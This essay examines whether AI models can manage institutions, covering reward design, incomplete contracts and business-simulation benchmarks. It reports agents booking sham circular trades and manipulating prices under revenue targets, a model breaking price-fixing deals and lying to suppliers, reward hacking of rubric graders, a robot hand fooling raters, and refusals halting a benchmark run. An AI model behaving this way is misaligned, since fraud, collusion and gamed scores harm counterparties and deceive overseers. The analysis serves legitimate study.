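In the 1980s, respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that this made the psychologist Philip Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" even meant. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts and waited to see how accurate they were. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than most of the experts.

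When nobody can wait for the results, a developer has to use agreement among experts as the standard, though it is an imprecise one. Suppose each pair of proposals in *TASTE* has a right answer, and each researcher finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For them to agree 77 per cent of the time, p has to be about 0.87. A model that was always right would then score about 87 per cent, because about 13 per cent of the labels would be wrong. Before discussion, and without any filtering, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time, so by the same calculation each would have been right about 62 per cent of the time.

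The calculation assumes that a right answer exists, and the recorded discussions suggest that it often doesn't. In 17 per cent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9 per cent, one didn't know about earlier work. Talking can clear up both kinds. In 23 per cent, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment could in principle settle. But in 21 per cent, they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, and no result would show that either was mistaken.

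Some researchers have tried to replace experts' opinions with an outcome. *TastyBench* scored papers by how fast other researchers cited them. Frontier models predicted citation speed poorly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

The disagreement in Nebraska was also partly about facts and partly about values. Bennett, the chancellor, closed four departments, and the Academic Planning Committee agreed with him about two of them, the rate expected by chance if each decision were a coin toss. An accountant could narrow the disagreement about facts, such as how much tuition a department brings in. The two sides also disagreed about what a state university owes to its students, its researchers and the state's employers. A developer can't settle that question by identifying the better judge, because leaders' results are too noisy to show who that is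 and the two sides wanted different results.

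## Why "run it well" is hard to write down as a goal

A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning has to settle a disagreement like Nebraska's, because the training requires a score. A program can't calculate that score from "run the university well", and the statistics department illustrates three reasons why it is hard to replace that instruction with a measurable goal.

Some goals are clear but hard to measure. Presumably everyone in Lincoln wants researchers in other departments to keep getting sound statistical advice. The university could count consultations, but a careless answer would count as much as a good one. A bad analysis may be discovered only years later, when someone fails to repeat the result.

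Other goals conflict, and nobody has set how much of one to give up for another. Closing the department saves $1.75 million a year. Suppose v is the yearly dollar value of everything the university loses by closing it. If the regents weighed the decision in these terms, their vote shows only that they put v below $1.75 million, which is too little information to score other options. Suppose a merger would save $1 million a year and lose half of v. Values of $1.2 million and $1.6 million for v are both consistent with the vote, but closure is better by $150,000 a year at the lower value, and the merger is better by $50,000 a year at the higher one.

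People also work out some of their goals while deciding. Chancellor Bennett's list of proposed closures included two architecture programmes, and the proposal led people to discover what they would give up to save a programme. Architecture found other savings and kept both. A reward written in September, when the list came out, would have favoured closures that the university no longer wanted by December.

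### Paying for what can be measured

Employers have a version of the measurement problem whenever they pay for results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured results, and an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. The employee will work a certain number of hours without any bonus, and is happy to split them as the employer asks. Once measured tasks earn a bonus, though, the employee loses money by spending an hour on any other task.

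Suppose a department head is willing to work 40 hours a week without a bonus, divided between winning grants and teaching. The university can count the grants but can't measure the quality of the teaching. If it offers a grant bonus large enough to get ten more hours of work, the head will spend all 50 hours on grants.

| Pay | g | t | Value if each task is useful alone, √g + √t | Value if both are essential, √(g × t) |
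|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 8.9 | 20 |
| Salary plus grant bonus | 50 | 0 | 7.1 | 0 |

The head works longer, but the university gets less. Even if each task is useful alone, the head would have to spend 80 hours a week on grants to match the value of the 40-hour week. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved more generally that when the unmeasured task is essential, as in the last column, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage, even if the employee doesn't mind risk.

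They used the result to explain why bonuses are rarer than simpler theories predict. In fast-food chains, for example, franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically get no explicit bonus. If neglect reduces the store's value, a franchisee bears the loss but a salaried manager doesn't, so a strong sales bonus would encourage the manager to run the store down.

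A fixed salary works for the department head because the head will teach decently without a bonus. A model's closest equivalent is whatever good habits it picked up from pretraining and imitation, and heavy reinforcement on a measured task could erode them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) concludes that developers may sometimes do better to weaken or omit the reward for an easily measured result. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another. A university could likewise let a model trained on measurable results handle purchasing and timetables, but keep it away from decisions about departments.

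### Columbia's class sizes

Columbia University rose from 18th in the U.S. News ranking of American universities in 1988, when it first appeared, to 2nd by the 2022 edition. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, wondered why, and in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (2022) he compared what Columbia had told U.S. News with the university's public records, including a class-by-class count of enrolments. In September 2022 the university published corrected figures in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets*.

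| Measure | Weight in the ranking | Reported | Thaddeus's estimate | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 8% | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% | 57% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most 96% | 95.3% |

Columbia's corrected class-size figure of 57 per cent may be below even Thaddeus's range because it is for a later term than the ranking data, and classes had been growing. Columbia sent no data for the next ranking and fell to 18th, according to BestColleges' *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking*. Its teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

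Columbia University blamed outdated or incorrect methods for the false data. In 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to students who had sued over the data (Reuters, *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit*, 2025). The proposed settlement covered about 22,000 former students and did not require the university to admit wrongdoing, according to a New York Times report quoted by TaxProf Blog (2025). A measure can fail like this even if nobody sets out to cheat. Thaddeus found that the discrepancies in student and faculty data always favoured Columbia, which could happen if staff look harder for errors that lower the score than for errors that raise it.

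The class-size measure would have been flawed even if Columbia had reported it accurately. By the corrected figures, 57 per cent of classes had fewer than 20 students and 74 per cent had fewer than 25. Columbia could have raised its true score by 17 points by capping classes of 20 to 24 at 19, which would have shut out up to five students per class and hardly changed the teaching for anyone else. The measure of faculty degrees has a similar flaw. The 66 members of Columbia College's faculty without the highest degree in their field include a Nobel Prize winner, and Thaddeus warns that a university trying to score well on this measure may hire for formal qualifications instead of merit.

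### Goals that take shape during the decision

The Columbia case is only a measurement problem if people know what good teaching is. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, doubted that universities have such settled goals. Drawing on seven studies of universities, they called these institutions organised anarchies because their goals are vague and inconsistent, their members don't fully understand how the institution works, and the people involved in decisions keep changing. They wrote that such an organisation "discovers preferences through action more than it acts on the basis of preferences".

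In their model, each decision is like a bin into which people throw whatever problems and favourite solutions they have at the time. They simulated it with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems. Each problem attached to a choice adds to the effort needed to make it, and both people and problems move towards whichever choice looks closest to being finished. As a result, the organisation often makes a choice before any problem has reached it, or after the problems have moved to another. In the simulation, large, rich universities resolved problems with 68 per cent of their decisions in good times, but with only 21 per cent when money first became tight.

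Those percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from counting real decisions, and Cohen and colleagues say that no real organisation fits the model completely. But Nebraska's budget cut does seem to fit their description of a decision that attracts unrelated problems. It began as a way to save $27.5 million and also became an argument about the chancellor, and the faculty senate voted for the chancellor's removal. A developer would have to decide whether a good result means a balanced budget, a chancellor the faculty will work with, or both.

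One way around this difficulty is to score how the model decides, by checking whether it consulted the people affected, gave its reasons and kept other options open. This suits an organisation that is still working out its goals. But a model could easily meet these criteria without letting them affect its decision. For example, it could consult every professor on campus and then do what it had already planned.

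### A reward as an incomplete contract

Lawyers and economists have long known that people can't write down everything they want from each other. A complete contract would state what an agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every situation, writing more terms costs too much, or a court couldn't check whether a condition had been met. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards for AI have gaps for much the same reasons, and call these gaps "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In their example, OpenAI rewarded a model for points in a boat-racing game, and it circled the targets collecting points and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which can produce far too many outputs for anyone to specify a reward for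 each.

People manage with incomplete contracts because much of the agreement is unwritten. A worker paid for each box carried across a room will walk round a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Like the worker, a chancellor with a bonus for saving $27.5 million would know without being told not to cancel courses that students need to graduate next month.

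Parties to a contract also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to revise it when they know more. A developer can similarly plan to revise a model's reward, which helps when a university is still working out its goals. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a capable model that expects a revision might withhold information to keep its current reward from being changed.

### Scoring work that has no answer key

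Developers who train models on open-ended work usually score it using people's comparisons, written lists of criteria, or other models, rather than trying to write the whole goal as a formula. With all three methods, they can score a plan on the day the model writes it, without waiting for its results.

With human comparisons, people read two answers and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number r, such that

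chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Reinforcement learning trains the main model to give answers with a high reward r. This suits management in one respect, because a regent may recognise the better of two plans without being able to define a good plan. But it handles disagreement badly. If 60 per cent of raters prefer closing the department to merging it, closure gets an r about 0.4 higher, whether the campus is bitterly split or everyone is mildly unsure.

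Raters also judge only what they can see. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand trained to grasp objects using people's judgements of video clips. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. A model writing closure plans could similarly learn to include confident enrolment forecasts that no regent has time to check.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points. A rubric for plans to close an academic program might give three points for counting lost tuition, three for letting current students finish, and two for naming every department that relies on the program's courses. Rubrics can include much of what experienced administrators know to check. They also force people to state how they trade off the criteria, since faculty can see that tuition is worth three points and argue for five.

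Models learn to earn these points without doing the work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three leading models from different developers check the results. With a weak grader, much of the apparent gain disappeared under the stricter checks. The trained models got credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for things they had only implied, and for mentioning roughly the right topic. A stronger grader reduced the problem but did not remove it. Where the rubric left out important faults, graders using it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before this training. The graders had applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric was incomplete, like a contract with a missing term.

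Training requires so many rubric scores that the grader is usually another model. A model grader can read thousands of long plans a day in full, but its biases become part of the goal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the tricks that work on such graders. For example, a closure plan might score higher if it includes claims that it is prudent and thoroughly researched.

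Developers have some defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed checks instead of a model's opinion where possible, and gives the grader only the information needed for each criterion. But while a program can check whether a plan's savings add up to $27.5 million, it can't check whether they will turn out to be a mistake for the university.

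### CoffeeBench

A business simulation has an advantage over all of these because it can calculate profit exactly. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, uses one to test how well models run a company and whether they do it honestly. Six AI agents run a small coffee trade as two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. Each firm starts with $7,000 and tries to earn as much as it can over 90 simulated days. The agents send each other messages, bargain over prices and buy on credit. Beans go stale, bad weather cuts the harvest, and a festival quadruples demand for two weeks.

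The model being tested runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Who runs the roaster | Roaster's net income | Gross margin | Net income of all six firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% | $44,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% | $54,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% | $51,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | 29% | $38,600 |
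| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% | $35,100 |
| A program following fixed rules | $3,163 | 34% | $34,800 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% | $33,400 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% | $43,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% | $29,500 |
| A program that does nothing | −$2,806 | 0% | $14,600 |

Three runs are too few to separate the top two, but both are far ahead of the rest. Sugiura and colleagues estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that a roaster could earn about twice what Sonnet earned. Three of the eight models did worse than the fixed rules.

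Sonnet won mainly by bargaining hard. Its offers averaged 15 per cent below the farmers' asking prices, and it paid about $4 a kilo for beans that cost other models $5 to $7. The two farmers together earned $3,100 in its runs, compared with $10,500 when Astra ran the roaster. An owner would choose Sonnet, but someone responsible for the whole coffee trade would prefer Astra. The regents of a public university are in some ways more like that person than like an owner.

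In these runs, no tested model traded with the rival roaster or even messaged it. Sugiura and colleagues then did 30-day runs in which they told the agents running both roasters that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 in revenue, more than any model had managed in that time without a target. They also told the agents that only revenue counted and that they could choose how to reach the target. Astra ran one roaster and various models ran the other.

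Astra suggested that the two firms sell each other 30 kilos of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilo, though consumers would never pay more than $30 a kilo. Each firm could book $30,000 of revenue, but neither would be better off. Sonnet, which had the same target, refused because the trade had no economic substance, while other models usually agreed to it.

In another version the target was $8,000 of net income. A sham trade raises net income too if the accounts keep unsold stock at its purchase price. Two copies of Astra each sold the other a kilo of raw beans for $12,000. Each booked a profit of nearly $12,000 on its sale, while the kilo it had bought stayed in its accounts as an asset worth $12,000. One of them then turned away real orders, because roasting would have used up the expensive kilo first. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, that included a sham trade.

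| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target, stock kept at purchase price | Income target, stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revaluing the stock at market prices cut the number of runs with sham trades from six in twelve to one. The two copies of Astra then began to manipulate the market price. Near the end of a run, they stopped selling their better coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

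Adding one sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the inflated trades under the revenue target in all three runs. The agents instead pursued revenue honestly, by selling real coffee below cost. Revenue averaged about $17,000, which missed the target, and the roaster lost between $2,000 and $4,000, whereas with the fraud it had roughly broken even. The target still damaged the company, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict even for an honest manager.

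Three runs per pairing are enough to show that this happens, but too few to estimate how often. The instructions also nearly invited it, and the simulation had no rule against such trades. But real boards set hard revenue targets too, and models have colluded on prices in other simulated businesses.

### Profit, boards and unwritten limits

A company can avoid some of these problems by rewarding a model for the profit of the whole business instead of for revenue. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to selling the firm to the agent, who then bears the cost of neglecting anything that affects profit. For the payroll company, profit over ten years would reflect price, support, staffing and the value of keeping a competitor busy. Profit is still a rough measure because the owners have to choose the period and the accounting rules. The revaluation result suggests that good accounts can prevent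 much of the cheating, and auditors already know to look for circular trades.

This reply barely applies to a university. A balanced budget keeps the university open but isn't its purpose, and nobody can buy or sell the benefits a state gets from having educated residents. Profit can guide the parts that sell something, such as car parks and student housing. The closest thing to a common measure for the whole institution is a ranking, which has the faults that Columbia's case exposed.

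A better reply is that boards have always supervised chief executives and presidents without a full statement of the goal. They ask questions, object to particular plans, change the executive's pay and sometimes dismiss the executive. This applies to universities almost as well as to companies. Nebraska's regents decided by vote what the university would do, without anyone agreeing on the value of v. A model could prepare the options and leave such choices to the regents.

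Supervising a model differs from training one, though. A board that graded its president every quarter would produce about 24 grades over the average American university presidency. Training needs far more, so developers would have to add rubrics and model graders, which have flaws of their own. The board's control could also become a formality. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. If no one but the model has read all the files, the board keeps its formal authority but may lose much of its real authority.

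Finally, a model may not need anyone to spell out the limits. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought a robot would need new tools to consult the norms by which a worker knows to avoid the vase. Language models have since read a great deal about what people expect of each other, and Sonnet turned down the sham trade although no rule forbade it. Astra probably also knew that auditors would object, since one sentence about an audit stopped it. For limits as widely known as the ban on fraud, the difficulty is getting a model to apply what it knows when its instructions encourage it to do otherwise, which looks easier than writing a complete contract.

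The same reply covers a university's general obligations, such as letting students finish their degrees and reporting class sizes truthfully. It is weaker for limits that depend on the place. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the vase may be sacred in one community, while in another nobody minds if it breaks because the boxes hold urgent medical supplies. Whether people would accept a merger but revolt over a closure likewise depends on the campus, and a model would have to learn this from the people there, as a new chancellor does.

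## AI models in charge of simulated companies

A simulated company's designers choose how to measure success, usually by the money in the bank on the last day. Simulations therefore show how well models run a business once somebody has settled its goal. They leave out the difficulty of stating a goal when people disagree about it, as a university's regents may. CoffeeBench simulated a single coffee roaster over 90 days. Other simulations last longer and include more of a chief executive's decisions.

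### How CEO-BENCH works

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen and colleagues put a model in charge of NovaMind, an invented company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The model runs it for 500 simulated days and can take any number of steps each week. Its score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

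The model has 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertising, funding research, adding computing capacity, negotiating with large customers and posting on a simulated social network. It can also search a database of orders, payments and complaints, and write programs to analyse them. The simulation never shows it how satisfied customers are, how much they would pay, or when a competitor will act.

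Customers belong to 26 groups, and each customer has their own budget and standards. They subscribe if the product seems good enough for its price, where roughly

perceived quality = quota factor × (product quality − overload − open complaints − in-product adverts + loyalty)

The quota factor falls below 1 when a plan doesn't allow as much use as the customer wants. Suppose a customer demands a quality of 50 at $25 a month and 65 at $40. If NovaMind's product rates 60, the customer will pay $25 but not $40. A competitor then launches something better, and the quality the customer demands at $25 rises to 62. NovaMind's product still rates 60, so the customer cancels on the next billing day, up to a month later. The model receives only the cancellation and has to infer the cause.

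Satisfaction also moves slowly, because customers remember how the product used to be:

satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × (perceived quality − quality demanded)

If λ is 0.9, satisfaction takes about a week to fall halfway to its new level after a sudden drop in quality. Satisfaction affects NovaMind's reputation, which multiplies the number of new customers each advertising dollar brings in. Cutting customer support therefore saves money at once but makes advertising less effective weeks later.

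Large customers bargain over price. One who would pay up to $100 a seat might offer $60, then $80, then $90, so a model can estimate the limit by turning down the early offers. If it turns down too many, the customer stops replying.

Competitors also copy NovaMind's improvements. A rival's launch can match 20 to 50 per cent of the general improvements that competitors have not yet copied. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy, so how NovaMind spends its development money matters as well as how much.

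### Two sets of results

Chen and colleagues first published results in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 led with $47.15 million, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*. The July version has much lower scores. Each figure below is the best of three runs.

| | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.2 million | $12.6 million |
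| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.4 million |
| A program following fixed rules | $15.8 million | $15.8 million |

In July, every other model finished below the $1 million it started with, and none beat the fixed rules.

It is unclear why the scores fell, but luck may be part of the reason. Opus 4.8 avoided bankruptcy in all three of its June runs, but only one ended above $1 million. That run made $27.8 million and the other two lost money, so three new runs of the same model in the same simulated market could easily have a best result of $2.4 million. But Fable 5's best result also fell, by almost three-quarters, so luck is less convincing as the whole explanation.

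Chen and colleagues may also have changed the simulator. The fixed rules earned $15.8 million both times, so if they changed it and reran the rules, the change probably affected only parts of the business that the rules never touch, such as deals with large customers. *CEO-BENCH* scores are best cited with the month.

The June runs show how unreliable most models were.

| Model | Bankrupt runs, out of three | Best final cash | Steps per simulated week |
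|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | $27.8 million | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $21.3 million | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | $390,000 | 14.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | $98,000 | 30.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | $70,000 | 13.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 0 | 51.5 |

Four more models also went bankrupt every time, and one of them, Grok 4.20, never got past day 37.

GPT-5.5 averaged $7.1 million over its three runs, because one success outweighed two bankruptcies. That average might satisfy an investor who owns shares in a hundred start-ups, but it wouldn't satisfy a family that owns one company, and a state couldn't accept that rate of bankruptcy for its university.

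### The fixed rules and the ceiling

The program that beat every model in July is simple. It sells three plans, at $12, $25 and $55, to one of 26 customer groups. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to it. It adds computing capacity as usage grows, and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research and never negotiates.

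The comparison favors the program in two ways. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rules on the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's random events, and reported the best. They also used the simulator's own table to pick the best advertising channel for the program's customers, while the models had to discover the best channel from sales data. The result still shows that a narrow plan, followed consistently, can make over $15 million in this market, and that models with far more options failed to find one as good. It doesn't show that any sensible fixed plan would beat a model.

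At the upper end, Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion. They assume that it wins every customer in all 26 groups at the highest price each group would bear, which brings in $6.7 billion in revenue and leaves $4.5 billion after costs. They then multiply the $4.5 billion by 0.49 to allow for delays, complaints and failed negotiations. The plan also requires starting all ten kinds of research project on the first day, which would cost $9.2 million when NovaMind has only $1 million. Chen and colleagues describe the estimate as a guide to how much room for improvement remains, not a strategy anyone could carry out. Fable 5's $12.6 million is about 0.6 per cent of the estimate, but this does not mean that it earned 0.6 per cent of what a good manager would. They did not report a score for a human manager, which would be a much more useful standard.

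### What the better runs had in common

In the June tests, Chen and colleagues found that the two leading models of the original line-up, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were better than the rest at finding things out. For each customer group, one of five advertising channels worked best, and the leaders put more of their budget into that channel. Most models put less than 20 per cent into it, which is worse than choosing at random.

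The leading models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than the other models did. Opus 4.8 wrote a small simulation of NovaMind's future customers to test, under assumptions from disastrous to optimistic, how much the company could afford to spend on advertising. GPT-5.5 reviewed old negotiations to estimate what different kinds of large customer would pay.

Both spent almost 90 per cent of their development money on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 10 per cent for Kimi K2.6 and 43 per cent for the remaining models. The fixed rules had the same focus, allocating $6,000 a day to improvements for one group and $200 to improvements for everyone. Competitors copy general improvements more easily, so this focus probably contributed to their success.

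Chen and colleagues also used two cruder measures. They judged how quickly a model detected a rival's launch by when the word "competitor" first appeared in its files, and how much it planned by how often it used the word "if". The leading models did well on both. Opus 4.7 also detected competitors quickly, but it never finished with more than $390,000. It tended to respond to setbacks by cutting spending and saving cash, which kept NovaMind in business but stopped it from growing.

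The successful runs had to spend money before they earned it. By day 30, the cash in Fable 5's best July run had fallen 37 per cent, to about $626,000, after spending on advertising, development and capacity, a loss that might have led a cautious board to replace the chief executive.

The *CEO-BENCH* score also counts only cash, although an owner would care about keeping customers too. In its best June run, Opus 4.8 gained many customers early, then switched to cutting costs and collecting what it could, and had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.5 kept its customers but ranked lower because it ended with $6.5 million less. A buyer would probably pay more for GPT-5.5's company because it still had a business.

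### A vending machine for a year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests a narrower job. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers. The score is the model's average final bank balance over five runs. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Opus 4.7 was $245 behind Opus 5, a gap much smaller than either model's margin of error.

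Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000, assuming profits of $206 a day for 302 days. Astra multiplied its initial $500 by about 31 but reached only a quarter of that estimate. Like NovaMind's ceiling, the estimate is a calculation rather than a result achieved by a person.

Results from one simulated business are a poor guide to results in the other.

| Model | *Vending-Bench 2*, average (starts with $500) | *CEO-BENCH*, best run (starts with $1 million) |
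|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $0.39 million (June) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11.3 million (July) |
| Claude Fable 5 | About $5,700 | $12.6 million (July) |

The three models' order reverses between the vending-machine test and NovaMind. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that once a model has found reliable suppliers and popular products for its vending machine, it can keep restocking and its balance rises steadily. That suits a careful model like Opus 4.7. NovaMind needs large investments that take months to pay off, so caution is a disadvantage there. If skill at running businesses were one general ability, the two tests should rank the models in mostly the same order. Three models are too few to settle whether it is, and the tests used different software, but a board shouldn't assume that the best model for one company is the best for another.

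Results from these tests also go out of date quickly. Astra's score was almost 40 per cent higher than the next model's. The *CEO-BENCH* results come from models released before August 2026, and the latest models may do much better.

### Price agreements, made and broken

In another Andon Labs simulation, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email each other under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating prices when they learned they would be competing. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) describes how Opus 5 signed price-fixing agreements while secretly cutting its own prices, broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

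The same article concludes that Opus 5 made its record $11,182 only by cheating. But $11,182 is also Opus 5's average in the ordinary version of the test, where each model runs its business without the other two. The money therefore probably didn't come from the competition, and it is uncertain how much the broken agreements earned.

Breaking a price-fixing agreement lowers prices for customers, but it would not legally protect the owner of a real company. Under American law, competitors commit an offense when they agree to fix prices, whether or not they keep to the agreement. An experienced executive would know this, and models trained on so much legal text could almost certainly state the rule. As with the sham coffee trades, the model probably had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it.

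### Which failures are failures of judgement

A model can lose a simulated company's money for reasons that have little to do with judgement. One is the program that passes the model information and carries out its commands. Chen and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, two popular coding programs. The models took far fewer actions and earned less than in a simple program the researchers had written. The researchers suspect that the instructions built into the coding programs were to blame, a problem an owner can fix in an afternoon.

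Refusals also affected Fable 5's results. One of its June runs ended because it refused to continue. In the other two, Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests that Fable 5 had refused, so the $47.15 million was partly Opus 4.8's work. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that testing the model without its safeguards would not settle how good it is, because the public can't use that version. A test with the safeguards on can also go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. The version with safeguards is still the relevant one for a company choosing a chief executive, and a leader who stops work in the middle of the year is a problem whatever the cause.

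Memory is harder to separate from judgement. In *CEO-BENCH*, the software clears the record of the model's actions at the start of each simulated week, but the model keeps its instructions and one file of notes. It can still look up every sale in the database, but not why it raised a price in week 12, unless it wrote the reason down.

In YC-Bench, by Muyu He and colleagues (2026), a model runs a start-up for a simulated year, beginning with $200,000 and eight employees. Only three of the twelve models tested made a profit, according to SuanNi, in *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation*. He and colleagues found that the use of notes was the best predictor of success. They also traced nearly half of all bankruptcies to models' failure to spot clients who were out to exploit them. That failure looks more like poor judgement of people. Good notes would help there too,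 since a model that records which clients cheated it can avoid them next time, but deciding what to record also takes judgement.

Forgetting can't fully explain the models' poor results. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days and told the models so, only GPT-5.5 made a profit, even though seven weeks of notes are easy to manage. Removing the competitor made the full 500-day simulation much easier. The models handled a long run better than a changing market.

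Many of the failures also involved feedback that was fairly quick and easy to find. The database showed how many customers each advertising channel had brought in, so a model could have compared five channels within weeks, but most didn't. Similarly, models in FM-Bench (2026), which runs for 20 simulated seasons, failed to learn hidden prices despite repeated feedback. This suggests that the models' failures came partly from a lack of ordinary analytical discipline, and not only from the late and scarce results described in the data claim. Developers should find that discipline much easier to train than a feel for ten-year strategy.

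Opus 4.7's repeated cost-cutting is a better example of poor judgement, because it was a safe response that was wrong for this company. The model had identified the competitor and retained information about the setback, and the software allowed it to invest.

A small monthly risk of failure becomes a large one over several years. In EnterpriseArena, a model manages a simulated company's finances for up to 132 months (11 years), and only 16 per cent of runs lasted to the end. If the risk of failure were the same every month, it would be about 1.4 per cent, since 0.986¹³² is about 0.16. At that rate, a model would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting the 5.9 years of an average American university presidency. The real risk probably varies, because a company with little cash is in more danger than a rich one. Even so, a model that looks dependable in a three-month trial may be unfit for the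 job.

### Practice in a simulator

The simulators used to test models can also train them, which removes much of the difficulty described in the data claim. Detecting a 2-point gain in yearly returns took 3,600 real companies in each of two groups, but a developer can create all 7,200 in a simulator. The best Opus 4.8 run in June cost $213 at Anthropic's customer prices. At that price, 7,200 runs would cost about $1.5 million, and the results would not take a year.

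A simulator can also show what would have happened otherwise. *CEO-BENCH* generates the luck in each part of the business separately, so that, for example, market research uncovers the same customer groups in the same order whatever the model does about prices. A developer can run two companies with the same luck and change one decision. If results in such pairs have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is

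n ≈ 16 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the results and δ is the difference to detect, as before. With a correlation of 0.9, the 3,600 falls to 360, and the cost to about $150,000. Results in *CEO-BENCH* vary far more than the 30 points assumed here, so the true cost would be higher. It would still be far less than the cost of experimenting on real companies.

Credit assignment remains difficult because the model gets one final score for a long series of steps. GPT-5.5 took about 35 steps a week, nearly 2,500 in a full run. A developer could instead score the model every week by its cash balance, but that would have penalised Fable 5's best run throughout its first month, when it was making the investments that later paid off. The interim score would need to reflect the value of customers, product and reputation. A developer can read those numbers directly in a simulator,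 which stores every customer's satisfaction, but a real company has to estimate them.

The more serious limit is that a simulator contains only the causes its designers wrote in. Chen and colleagues represent NovaMind's product by a quality score because they found no reliable way to evaluate new product ideas. They also left out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors. NovaMind has budgets for development and support but no staff who might resign or hide bad news, so a model can't practise the conversations that filled most of the week for Mintzberg's executives, however many times it runs the company.

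More practice can't correct an error in the simulator. Suppose the payroll company trains a model in a simulation where customers leave only because of price or quality. Real customers also leave when the tax law changes and the company is slow to update its software. If this omission makes the simulator overstate the benefit of a price cut by 3 points, it will still be overstated by 3 points after a billion episodes.

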